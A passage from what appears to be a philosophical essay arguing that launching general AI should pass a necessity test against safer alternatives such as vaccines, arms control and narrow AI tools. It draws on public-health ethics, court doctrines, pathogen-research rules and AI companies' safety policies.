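Ending ageing is a harder case because it is a different good from protection against pandemics and nuclear war, and Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. McMahan's view does not rule out counting this benefit, since he thinks benefits outside a war's just cause may sometimes offset harm to innocent people. But general AI may not be the only way to end ageing, since specialised AI or ordinary medicine might also produce therapies. Someone who defends AI as protection against pandemics and nuclear war also cannot switch to ageing when a safer protection is found, unless they are prepared to argue that longer lives are worth a risk of extinction.

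A developer might reply that it has no duty to pay for vaccines or arms control. Oberman describes a man escaping from a burning building who could carry out either a baby or a caged parrot, but carrying either would risk his life. He may have no duty to rescue either. But if he takes the risk and saves the parrot, he acts wrongly, because once he is willing to take that risk, he must save the baby. Similarly, a company that is willing to spend billions to reduce existential risk can't ignore a safer way of doing so just because it never had to help. Oberman allows people to turn down the better option if it would require a greater sacrifice, but not merely because they prefer the other one. A company could say that vaccines would lose money and AI will make it, but its reason for choosing AI would then be profit rather than protection.

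### A worked comparison

This example uses invented figures, given in percentage points of existential risk over a century. Suppose the risk from everything except AI is 6 points. A package of narrow measures, such as pandemic defences and narrow AI tools, would avert 3 of those points but add 0.2 points of new risk. General AI would avert 5.4 points but add 5. For simplicity, the example assumes the risks do not overlap, so the points can be added and subtracted.

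If people do nothing, the total risk is 6 points. General AI lowers it to 5.6, so it is barely proportionate when imposed and averted risks are weighted equally. The narrow measures lower it to 3.2. Compared with them, general AI imposes 4.8 more points of risk and averts only 2.4 more, so it fails the necessity condition. Adding general AI to the narrow measures would also fail, because it would impose 5 points and could avert at most the 3 points of the original risk that those measures leave.

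If the narrow measures work badly and avert only 0.5 points, general AI just passes, because it now averts 4.9 points more than they do and still imposes 4.8 more. With the other figures unchanged, it passes whenever the narrow measures avert 0.6 points or less, which is a tenth of the non-AI risk.

The last column of the table applies a strict lesser-evil standard by counting each imposed point five times.

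| Comparison | Extra points imposed | Extra points averted | Equal weight | Imposed risk counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI against doing nothing | 5 | 5.4 | Passes | Fails (25 against 5.4) |
| Effective narrow measures against doing nothing | 0.2 | 3 | Passes | Passes (1 against 3) |
| General AI against effective narrow measures | 4.8 | 2.4 | Fails | Fails (24 against 2.4) |
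| Weak narrow measures against doing nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | Passes | Fails (1 against 0.5) |
| General AI against weak narrow measures | 4.8 | 4.9 | Passes | Fails (24 against 4.9) |

Under the strict standard, general AI fails every comparison. It fails against doing nothing at any weight above 1.08, so that result doesn't depend on McMahan's exact ratio. The weak narrow measures also fail the strict standard, because they do too little good for the risk they impose. At fivefold weight, general AI that still averted 5.4 points could pass if it imposed no more than 1.08 points when the only alternative was doing nothing, or no more than 0.68 points when the effective narrow measures were available.

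Even equal weight may be too generous to general AI. Suppose the launch comes at the start of the century and the 5.4 points of benefit arrive evenly over the hundred years. A person with 40 years left would face all 5 points of the launch risk but get only about 2.2 points of the benefit. Much of the rest would go to people not yet born.

### When experts disagree about the risk

The necessity test depends on what a reasonable person would believe given the available evidence, but estimates of AI's risk differ by orders of magnitude. In a footnote to *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar describes a problem that may explain some of the disagreement. The risk of an act depends on how much detail its description includes. Throwing a grenade is risky in general, but throwing one in exactly the right way might hurt nobody. Lazar is unsure how to choose a description without being arbitrary.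 Launching general AI could likewise be described as releasing another software product, creating something more capable than its makers, or deploying one system that has passed certain tests. People who start from different descriptions can reach very different estimates from the same facts.

The verdict can depend on how conflicting expert estimates are combined. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one expert puts the risk from general AI at 0.1 points and another at 10, and that there is no reason to trust either more than the other. Their average is about 5 points, so general AI still fails against the effective narrow measures. But the geometric mean, which some people prefer for estimates that differ by large factors, is 1 point. General AI would then impose only 0.8 points more risk than the narrow measures and avert 2.4 points more, so it would pass at equal weight.

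The ordinary average is the better choice. If one mechanic says a car's brakes have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and an equally good mechanic says 1 in 10, a driver who trusts them equally should expect about a 1 in 20 chance of failure. Even if the first mechanic's estimate were zero, the average would still be 1 in 20. General AI passes the defensive test against the effective narrow measures only if it imposes no more than 2.6 percentage points of risk. Anyone who thinks the pessimistic expert has more than about a one in four chance of being right should put the risk above that limit.

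Averaging experts' risk estimates gives a lot of influence to whoever names the highest figure. It would be absurd if anyone could block a technology by naming a large number, so a reasonable person would give more weight to experts with better arguments and evidence. The benefits have to be treated the same way. If there is a real chance that general AI would avert far more risk than the narrow measures, that chance counts in its favour.

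Developers shouldn't rely only on their own risk estimates. If they did, the most optimistic one would probably launch first, even if all the others thought the risk too high. Lazar's reasonable person is a better standard because a developer's private confidence wouldn't be enough to justify launching.

Tests can narrow the disagreement, but perhaps not enough. In one of Bostrom's models, the developer starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and the developer runs a new test each time the risk has dropped by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of failing a test. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing.

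Bostrom says that such tests usually could not tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, and that they are better at separating "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones. In the worked comparison, a few points decide the verdict, so a system could pass every test and still impose unnecessary risk. It may be easier to learn more about the alternatives than to measure AI risk this precisely. Lowering the benefit of the narrow measures from 3 points to 0.5 reversed the equal-weight verdict without any new information about AI.

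## The least restrictive alternative in public-health ethics and law

Public health officials often must choose between a harsh measure and a gentler one without knowing exactly how well either would work. In *Public Health Ethics*, Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002) proposed five conditions for deciding when protecting public health justifies overriding other moral claims, such as liberty, privacy and fairness.

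1. Effectiveness: the measure will probably protect public health.
2. Proportionality: its probable benefits outweigh the moral claims it infringes.
3. Necessity: no less morally troubling strategy would achieve the goal.
4. Least infringement: officials infringe people's claims no more than the goal requires.
5. Public justification: officials explain the infringement to the people affected, giving reasons they could in principle accept.

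Childress and colleagues don't think any formula can settle every conflict between these claims. They also disagreed about the third condition, necessity, and some of them thought the word was too strong. They kept the condition because a policy could meet the first two just by doing more good than harm, even if a less restrictive policy would have done the same good.

### A patient with tuberculosis

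Suppose a man has infectious tuberculosis in his lungs, and officials are considering confining him to a hospital until he finishes months of treatment. He could instead live at home under directly observed therapy, in which a health worker watches him take each dose.

Whether confinement is effective depends partly on how long he can infect other people. *National Tuberculosis Coalition of America Guidelines for Respiratory Isolation and Restrictions* (Shah, Dansky and colleagues, 2024) concludes that most patients are unlikely to pass on the disease after the first one to three days of effective treatment, and recommends lifting restrictions after five days in most cases. After that, the main reason to confine the man is to make sure he finishes the course, because he could become infectious again if he stopped.

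Keeping a tuberculosis patient away from other people for five days is probably proportionate, especially if he would otherwise share a room with small children. Confining him for months because he might stop taking his pills is much harder to justify, and it also looks unnecessary. Childress and colleagues say that, other things being equal, officials should offer patients incentives to finish treatment before resorting to detention. According to *Tuberculosis, human rights, and law reform* (2020), treatment in the community has proved the most effective approach for people with contagious tuberculosis, though officials may sometimes have to isolate a patient by force.

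Even home supervision might be unnecessary. *Ethical aspects of directly observed treatment for tuberculosis* (2013) found no good evidence that cure rates improve when health workers watch patients take their drugs. If patients do just as well unsupervised, officials should let them take their pills on their own.

If officials restrict the man, least infringement favours keeping him at home rather than in hospital and letting him go outdoors, where he is less likely to infect others. Public justification requires them to tell him why they are restricting him. Their case is weaker if they never gave him a workable way to get treatment. *XDR-TB in South Africa* (Andrews, Basu and colleagues, 2007) cites a New York working group that condemned detaining patients before trying to fix such failures.

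New evidence can change whether a measure is justified. According to Childress and colleagues, early proposals to make pregnant women take HIV tests met none of the five conditions. Then researchers found that the drug zidovudine could stop a mother passing the virus to her baby. This shifted the argument in favour of some kind of screening, and the debate turned to whether to offer the test to all pregnant women or require it of those in high-risk communities.

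### Whether necessity and least infringement are the same

In the tuberculosis case, necessity seems to concern whether to detain the man at all, while least infringement seems to concern how strictly to confine him. But Allen and Selgelid (2017) argue in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* that the two conditions are logically equivalent.

They argue that a measure is "necessary" if no less infringing measure would reach the goal. The word can't mean that the measure is the only possible way to reach the goal. If officials could either detain patients or pay them to finish treatment, neither method would be the only way, so both would fail. A measure that is necessary in their sense is also the least infringing one, so any measure that passes one condition passes the other.

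Childress and colleagues suggest that a coercive measure should be necessary "in degree as well as in kind". Officials might first choose the mildest kind of measure, such as a tax rather than a ban, and then the mildest version of it. Allen and Selgelid reply that a 1,000,000 per cent tax on sugary drinks would raise the price of one to about $30,000, which amounts to a ban. They add that a 20 per cent tax in only the poorest areas might be more unjust than an equally effective nationwide ban. Officials should therefore compare all the moral objections to particular measures.

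Similarly, narrow AI tools may usually be safer than general AI, but a narrow tool for designing viruses could be more dangerous than a general chatbot of modest ability.

### When the gentler measure may work less well

Allen and Selgelid apply their analysis to a dispute about trans fats, which increase the risk of heart disease. Resnik argued in 2010 that the bans several places in the United States had adopted might be unnecessary, because education and compulsory labelling might work just as well. Wilson and Dawson replied that Resnik had counted only the loss of liberty. They argued that people would very probably die while officials waited to see whether labels worked, and that he had given no reason to think those deaths mattered less than the freedom to buy trans fats.

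Wilson and Dawson also objected to the principle of the least restrictive alternative itself. If officials use it only to choose between policies that are equally good overall, they said, it is just a tie-breaker. If officials use it for more than that, they count liberty twice, because they have already weighed liberty when judging proportionality and necessity.

Allen and Selgelid answer the charge of double counting with the analogy of a plant, which needs sunlight and enough water, but not so much water that it drowns. Two of these conditions concern water and only one concerns sunlight, but this doesn't give water too much importance, because the plant dies if any condition fails. They also deny that the least infringement condition is a tie-breaker in favour of liberty, since it covers infringements of any moral consideration, including fairness.

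Allen and Selgelid agree that Resnik should have considered more than liberty, but they think Wilson and Dawson misread necessity as requiring the best balance of benefits over costs. Suppose an education campaign produces 10 units of benefit at a cost of 1, while quarantine produces 20 at a cost of 10. The campaign has the better ratio, but quarantine does twice as much good. Allen and Selgelid say that necessity, as Childress and colleagues define it, can't be used to choose between the two, because it applies only when comparing equally effective measures.

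This is a fair reading of Childress and colleagues, whose tuberculosis example assumes that all else is equal. But it would let officials choose a harsh measure that worked very slightly better, a problem Lazar found with a similar rule for self-defence. Quarantine narrowly passes on Lazar's definition, because it adds 10 units of benefit and 9 of burden compared with the campaign. Wilson and Dawson might agree if "balance" means benefits minus burdens, since quarantine then scores 10 and the campaign 9.

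Kass proposed a rougher rule in 2001, which Allen and Selgelid also discuss. Under it, officials must choose the option that poses less risk to people's moral claims, provided that the benefits "are not significantly reduced". A test for AI must similarly allow for differences in effectiveness, because nobody expects vaccines or arms control to remove exactly as much risk as general AI would.

### Pursuing AI and its alternatives together

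Allen and Selgelid also argue that least infringement should apply only when officials are choosing one measure to achieve one specific goal. In an outbreak, quarantine slows the spread of the disease, while extra medicine helps people who are already ill. Both protect public health, so if officials could use only the least infringing way to do that, they might have to hand out medicine and give up quarantine, even if using both would save more lives.

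Someone who wants to build general AI can make a similar argument. Governments can fund vaccines and negotiate arms control while companies build both narrow tools and general AI. On this view, safer measures do not make general AI unnecessary, just as medicine does not make quarantine unnecessary.

But Allen and Selgelid's argument allows an additional measure only if it increases the net benefit. For general AI, that means comparing the safer measures alone with those measures plus general AI. General AI gets credit only for reducing the non-AI risk that remains after people have used the safer measures.

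The table extends the earlier comparison, which uses invented figures in percentage points, to people who use both the narrow measures and general AI. It assumes that in combination the narrow measures still halve the non-AI risk and general AI still removes nine-tenths of it.

| What people do | Non-AI risk left | New risk added | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| General AI alone | 0.6 | 5 | 5.6 |
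| Narrow measures alone | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Both | 0.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

General AI and the narrow measures each lower the total risk compared with doing nothing, so anyone who judged them separately would approve both. But using both leaves a total risk of 5.5 points, while using the narrow measures alone leaves 3.2. General AI would be worth adding only if it imposed less than 2.7 points of new risk.

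The measures might also affect one another. Adding general AI would do more good than the table shows if it made vaccines much quicker to develop, and less if it drew scientists and money away from pandemic defence.

Some alternatives can't be combined with general AI. For example, nobody can launch it this year and also wait ten years to see whether safety research makes it less dangerous. The argument for combining measures therefore doesn't support premise 5, which says that waiting would not do better.

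### The test in court

Childress and colleagues compare their conditions to strict scrutiny, the test that US courts apply when a law limits a fundamental liberty. The government must show that it has a compelling interest, that its methods are strictly necessary and that it has chosen the least restrictive alternative.

In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Arkansas law that required every teacher in a state school or college to file a yearly list of every organisation they had belonged to or regularly supported in the past five years. B. T. Shelton, a Little Rock teacher who belonged to a civil rights organisation, refused, and his school district did not renew his contract. The Court accepted that Arkansas could investigate whether its teachers were fit to teach, but it struck the law down because many of the ties they had to list could have no bearing on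 their work. It held that it must judge such a broad law in the light of "less drastic means for achieving the same basic purpose".

The Siracusa Principles (1984), international guidance on when states may limit rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, include a similar requirement. As Allen and Selgelid report, principle 10 requires a limit to respond to a pressing need and be proportionate to its aim. Principle 11 adds that a state may use "no more restrictive means than are required". These two principles impose separate requirements, unlike the two conditions in Childress and colleagues' framework.

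Canada's version comes from *R v Oakes* (1986), in which the Supreme Court struck down a section of the Narcotic Control Act. A law that limits a right must have an important objective and be rationally connected to it. The law must also impair the right as little as possible, a condition lawyers call minimal impairment, and its benefits must outweigh its harms.

Courts applying the *Oakes* test do not require an alternative to be equally effective. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* explains that a government doesn't have to accept a less effective measure, but can't reject one merely because it is slightly less effective. The government must show that no less restrictive measure would achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". This test demands more of the government than the equal-effectiveness rule, but it is less exact than Lazar's definition, because a court can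 ask whether an alternative is good enough without calculating what the extra benefit is worth. On the Canadian approach, measures that halved existential risk might well count as an alternative to general AI even if general AI would reduce it further.

Canadian courts also restrict how a government may describe its objective. The government can't present its chosen means as the objective, which Oberman's test also rules out, and it can't defend an old law by inventing a new purpose for it.

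Courts have been less willing to accept cost as an excuse. The Supreme Court of Canada has traditionally not allowed governments to limit rights just to save money, though in 2004 it accepted that a fiscal crisis could justify doing so. In *Shelton*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that it had given governments more leeway to pursue efficiency in cases that raised other constitutional issues.

Wilkinson (2007), in *Contagious Disease and Self-Defence*, argues on moral grounds that officials don't always have to choose a slightly less restrictive way to control a disease if it would be much more expensive. He compares this to self-defence, where a person should avoid an attack if possible but doesn't have to move to Australia and change identity to do so.

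Wilkinson's argument limits how much people must sacrifice to spare someone who threatens them, but most of the people whom general AI endangers threaten nobody. The argument therefore gives AI developers a weaker case for rejecting a safer measure because it is expensive.

### Applying the test to restrictions on AI

Borrowing any of these tests for AI raises a difficulty, because they were devised to restrain governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* notes that many people think government interventions especially need moral justification. An AI company is not a government, and a law that stopped it from building general AI would limit its liberty, so the company could use the test against the law. For example, it could ask why safety tests, licences or compulsory insurance would not have been enough.

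Childress and colleagues say that people who act outside government with private funds often have more freedom than officials, because they don't have to justify themselves to the public in the same way. Following John Stuart Mill, they distinguish conduct that mainly affects the person who chooses it from conduct that endangers others without their consent. They think society may use coercion to prevent people from imposing serious risks on others. Launching general AI would endanger billions of people who had not agreed to it, so a developer has a weaker claim to be left alone than a motorcyclist who won't wear a helmet.

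The test can apply to both developers and governments without contradiction. Locking a tuberculosis patient in a hospital may be unnecessary, but that doesn't entitle him to teach a crowded class on his first day of treatment. Similarly, a total ban on general AI systems might be unnecessary because licensing would work, but that wouldn't entitle a company to launch one without a licence.

Wilkinson thinks self-defence can justify isolating people who are contagious, even through no fault of their own, but that it can't justify quarantining everyone who has been exposed, because some of them will be harmless bystanders. A limit on projects to build general AI resembles isolation if those projects really are dangerous. A law that also stopped hospitals using narrow tools to find tumours would be more like quarantine.

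Comparing restrictions requires a way to measure them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranks public health measures on a ladder from doing nothing, through information and incentives, to removing a choice altogether. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, objects that the ladder measures how much choice people lose, when it should measure whether they lose valuable freedoms.

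Byskov's approach could change which AI policy counts as least restrictive. A ban on the few largest AI projects would be at the top of the ladder because it removes a choice. A heavy tax on all computing would be lower, although it would burden students and hospitals as well as AI companies. On Byskov's approach, the ban could be less restrictive if the freedom to build general AI matters less than what everyone else would lose under the tax.

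### Who has to prove necessity

Childress and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use coercion. That person must honestly believe it is necessary and have reasons for believing so, but usually doesn't have to try the alternatives first and show that they fail. Canadian law also puts the burden on whoever defends a limit on a right, normally the government. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the government must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, and reason and logic may be enough where scientific evidence is inconclusive.

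Allen and Selgelid reject this way of assigning the burden. When officials delay an effective measure to learn more about the alternatives, they should arguably have to justify people's loss of benefits in the meantime. And someone who claims that education would work as well as a ban should provide evidence. Allen and Selgelid would rather not give either side the burden. They suggest judging measures by degree, so that officials could consider how confident they are that a measure will do little harm.

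There is a good case for putting the burden on AI developers, because they would be imposing the risk, they know most about their own systems, and a mistake could be permanent. Under the standard that Childress and colleagues set, developers would need good reasons, that others could examine, for thinking that vaccines and arms control would fall well short. They would not have to wait until those measures had failed.

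There is also a case for putting the burden of proof on people who want to stop developers, because they would be using the force of law. Delay could also harm people, just as some might have died while officials tested food labels. If critics had to prove nothing, they could block any technology by naming an alternative that nobody had shown to work.

Considering how bad each possible mistake would be can help settle how much proof to require. Let *L* be the loss from launching general AI when people should have waited, and *D* the loss from waiting when they should have launched. Someone trying to minimise expected loss should launch only if their confidence that launching is right exceeds *L* / (*L* + *D*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which matches the balance of probabilities. If a wrongful launch would be ten times as bad as a wrongful delay, the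 threshold is about 91 per cent.

For a short delay, *L* is probably much larger than *D*, because a wrongful launch could kill everyone, while waiting a year would usually leave the option of launching later. So the burden of proof should fall mainly on developers. The risk of nuclear war or a pandemic builds up over time, so a longer delay would increase *D*, and developers would need less proof.

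Critics should have to name a specific alternative and give some evidence that it would work. A government that restricts AI should have to explain why a milder rule would not be enough, though it would need less evidence for a temporary limit on launches than for a permanent ban on research. Some rules for research on dangerous pathogens already require people proposing a study to show that there is no safer way to do it.

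## Rules that make risky projects show there is no safer way

*The Nuremberg Code* (1947) comes from the judgment of American judges who tried Nazi doctors for experimenting on concentration camp prisoners. It sets out ten conditions for acceptable experiments on people. The second is that an experiment should yield results that are useful to society and "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". According to the judges' preamble, people who defended human experiments already justified them by appealing to results that nobody could get any other way, and the second condition makes this a requirement.

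Since the two conditions are separate, consent doesn't excuse a needless experiment. A doctor shouldn't infect a willing volunteer with malaria if a blood sample would provide the same information.

The Code has little legal force. According to Jewish Virtual Library, none of the findings against the defendants mentioned it, and neither American nor German national law adopted it, though it influenced many international statements on research ethics.

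### The dispute over pandemic pathogens

Some scientists have made viruses more dangerous to learn how a natural strain might start a pandemic. An accident could infect people far from the laboratory who never agreed to take part. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, applied the reasoning of the Nuremberg Code to this work. They estimated that ten American high-containment laboratories working for ten years would have nearly a 20 per cent chance of at least one accidental infection. They also cited an estimate that such an infection would have at least a 10 per cent chance of spreading widely. Together, these figures imply a roughly 2 per cent chance that an accidental infection would spread widely over the decade.

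Lipsitch and Galvani argued that safer research, such as work on vaccines and on strains already circulating, would also produce more useful knowledge for public health. If they are right, the dangerous experiments fail every version of the necessity condition, because the alternative is safer and more useful.

Defenders of the experiments replied that the safer studies answer different questions. Studying existing strains shows what viruses have already done, but not necessarily what they could do next.

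Both sides could be right, because a dangerous experiment might reveal something that no other study could and still do less for public health than a better vaccine. If we apply Oberman's test for describing aims, scientific curiosity about one virus is not worth a 2 per cent risk of a pandemic, but a discovery that let health officials stop an outbreak might be. The dispute is therefore partly about how useful the experiment's unique findings would be, a factual question that the defenders' reply doesn't settle.

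### The US rule and its replacement

The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014. In January 2017 the White House recommended criteria for reviewing them, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its own version that December. Reviewers had to find that a project's benefits justified its risks and that there were "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" with less risk.

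This wording favoured applicants in two ways. A safer method didn't count as an alternative if it was slightly less informative, so a small gain in knowledge could justify a large extra risk. Lazar found the same fault in similar rules for self-defence. Applicants also chose the research question, so a vaccine study couldn't count as an alternative to an experiment on how a virus spreads.

The published record of decisions covers only three projects. In 2018 a funding agency sent HHS two projects that the 2014 pause had affected. According to HHS, its reviewers found no less risky way to answer the same questions, recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and accepted both. The agency released the money in 2019. For the third project, the reviewers accepted only part of the proposed work. Three cases are too few to show how strict the test was, but in the first two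 it led to safer versions of the same experiments rather than different research.

In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy that brought these experiments and other research that could be misused under one system. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous work of this kind and called for a new policy, so the 2024 policy had almost no time to affect which projects went ahead.

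The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), does not require researchers to show that no safer method exists. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The ban rests on a judgement of proportionality about the whole class, so proving that there is no alternative would not exempt a project. For borderline projects, researchers must submit an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to keep the work out of the banned class. An independent body then reviews the project using criteria it writes itself, so it could bring back the alternatives test.

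Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the ban. Infectious disease experts cited in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Unlike a ban, a case-by-case test could allow an unusual project whose benefits nothing else could supply, but its result can depend on how an applicant phrases the question.

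### What "the same question" means for AI

An AI company could defend almost any training run under the 2017 wording by asking what a model ten times larger can do, because no smaller model will fully answer that question. But if the question is how to detect a new disease sooner, a narrow AI tool or wider testing of sewage might be enough. A company that defends general AI as protection against other dangers has to be judged on questions about how to reduce those dangers.

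Answering some safety questions does seem to require powerful models. Researchers can't be sure that a method for controlling today's systems will work on far more capable ones until they try it on something similar. But finding these answers, like providing protection from dangerous AI, counts in a company's favour mainly if others will build such systems anyway.

Even then, the largest run may not be the best place to start. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Meanwhile, OpenAI used smaller-scale training to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The smaller runs were a less risky way to answer part of the safety question, but OpenAI was using them to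 prepare for the large run, not to replace it.

### A motorway through a bird reserve

European environmental law requires a broader search for alternatives. Under Article 6(4) of the EU's Habitats Directive (1992), a government may approve a plan or project that would harm a protected nature site only if there are no alternative solutions and there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest". It must also compensate for the damage, for instance by restoring habitat elsewhere. Even a motorway of great public value fails the test if another route would meet the same need.

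The EU's Court of Justice applied the article in *Commission v Portugal* (2006). Portugal had built part of the motorway from Lisbon to the Algarve through Castro Verde, a protected area for birds, although its own environmental study had predicted serious harm. The authorities had considered other routes that still crossed the edge of the protected area, but none that avoided it completely.

Portugal lost, although the court did not find that any of the unexamined routes would have been better. It was enough that nobody could immediately rule those routes out, even if they had some difficulties, as Portugal claimed. The court also thought it irrelevant that the finished motorway might have done no harm, because there was doubt about this when the authorities approved it. Lazar treats the lucky grenade-thrower the same way.

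An AI developer that compared only three ways of training a large general model would be repeating Portugal's mistake, because all three could be worse than a narrow tool or no new model at all. The analogy is imperfect because every alternative route would still have carried cars to the Algarve, while vaccines and arms control don't do everything general AI might do. That makes the options harder to compare, but the developer should still include them.

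### What AI rules require

AI law already contains an alternatives test for protecting privacy. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias only if they cannot do so with other data. Among the main laws on catastrophic risks, the Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and mitigate serious risks, and California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for doing so. Neither law requires a developer to show that nothing safer could provide the benefits.

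AI companies' safety policies also concern how to make a model safe enough to train or release, not whether people need it. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). When it first made the comparison in 2024, every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

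In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more demanding process in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. Ideally these would be safety cases, "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" like those in other dangerous industries. In a Chinese report on the proposal, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 writes that the case must cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Someone from another team would write a dissenting report that looked for flaws and gave an independent view of the risk. Any senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run.

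These checks are serious, but they all concern whether the run is safe enough. The dissenter's job is to find flaws in the safety argument, not to propose a less dangerous project. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar standard, under which OpenAI judges at each stage whether its combined protections are "sufficient". OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. It is therefore prepared in principle not to build, but only because of a failure of control, and not because there is a safer way to get the same benefits.

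Anthropic's five proposed principles for legislation also would not make a company compare its model with other ways of achieving the same aim. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the principles, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 30 November. They include risk assessments before training begins, outside testing, and a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. They would also let regulators stop a model that posed unacceptable risks.

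There is a reasonable case for judging whether a project is safe without considering alternatives. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei modeled an earlier proposal on aviation safety. Aircraft inspectors check that a plane is safe to fly, not whether its passengers could take the train instead. When a risk is tiny and people accept it voluntarily, looking for alternatives isn't worth the effort. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's belief that people can make AI's risks "very small" with the right choices. If he is right, and developers can prove it, an alternatives test would rarely change the decision.

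But OpenAI acknowledges that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. While a large risk remains possible, a sufficiency test can give the wrong result. Suppose that, in the earlier comparison, safeguards reduced general AI's risk from 5 points to 3, which a regulator considered acceptable. General AI would pass the regulator's test but fail the necessity condition, because the effective narrow measures set the limit at 2.6. Lowering the acceptable level to 2.6 would solve the problem only until the alternatives improved.

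### Reviewing the alternatives to a training run

A review of alternatives could build on OpenAI's safety case, which would include an estimate of the risk from the proposed training run. The developer would also have to state the run's aim as a result that people outside the company could value, such as reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic by a certain amount. "Training the most capable model in the world" would not qualify, because it makes the means part of the aim.

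Reviewers would then compare the run with other options. Someone outside the company should be able to add options too. If a developer defended a run as protection against pandemics, for example, an outsider might suggest air filters, which a company that only trains general models has little reason to think of. The comparison for that run might look like this.

| Alternative | What reviewers would need to find out |
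|---|---|
| Use existing models with more human help | How much of the work they can already do, and what the delay would cost |
| Train a smaller general model | Which useful abilities would be lost, and how much risk would go with them |
| Train a narrow biology tool | Whether it would serve the aim, and whether attackers could misuse it |
| Spend the money on vaccines, air filters and disease detection | How much pandemic risk this would remove, and how soon |
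| Run the same training a year later | How much safer it would be, and how much other risk would build up meanwhile |

Reviewers would compare the proposed run with each alternative and ask whether the run's extra protection was worth its extra risk. They shouldn't require an alternative to be equally effective, although the 2017 pathogen rule did. They also shouldn't approve the run just because each alternative fell short on its own, since people could combine several.

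A review of a single training run could still miss the larger danger. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, each run may seem to carry a small risk and a worthwhile benefit, even if the series leads to something nobody would have approved at the start. The Habitats Directive addresses a similar problem by requiring governments to assess a project's effects in combination with other plans and projects. An AI review would likewise have to cover the whole programme, including the later models the run was meant to make possible.

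General models also have more uses than any developer can list in advance. A review that required an alternative for every possible use would always favour the general model. It would be fairer to count only the benefits the developer could support with evidence, plus some allowance for unexpected ones. The same allowance should apply to unexpected harms.

The review would also need legal backing. HHS could apply its pathogen test because it was paying for the research. Private companies fund most of the largest AI training runs, so a government would need a licensing law or a similar power to make them wait for the result. A company could voluntarily review its own designs, but it can't decide for everyone whether a government should buy air filters instead of letting the company train a model. A public body would have to make that comparison, using evidence from the developer about its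 own system.

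## How large the other risks are and what bar they set

The comparisons so far used invented figures, with the risk from everything except AI set at 6 percentage points over a century. Several people and groups have published real estimates, which differ by large factors and don't all measure the same thing.

### The published estimates

The best-known figures come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. They are his own judgements of the chance of existential catastrophe, not just extinction, over the following hundred years. Ord warns in the caption to his table that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a generally admiring forum post, describes even that range as surprisingly precise for such a subject.

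The Forecasting Research Institute gathered a second set of forecasts in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports that the tournament compared 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions, with 32 AI experts and 48 experts on other existential risks. Participants worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. Extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar describes this method as too new to have been shown to identify accurate long-range forecasters. Because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, the organisers asked the pandemic questions in a separate survey afterwards,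 without the team discussion.

The oldest set comes from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, which asked participants about extinction before 2100.

All estimates in the table are percentages, and the tournament and conference figures are medians. Nuclear specialists gave the experts' figure for nuclear war, and AI specialists gave the experts' figure for AI. A dash means the cited sources give no figure.

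| Source of risk | Ord, existential, 100 years | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts, extinction by 2100 | 2008 conference, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.55 | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3 | 0.01 | – | 2 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01 | 0.0018 | – | – |
| Climate change | 0.1 | – | – | – |
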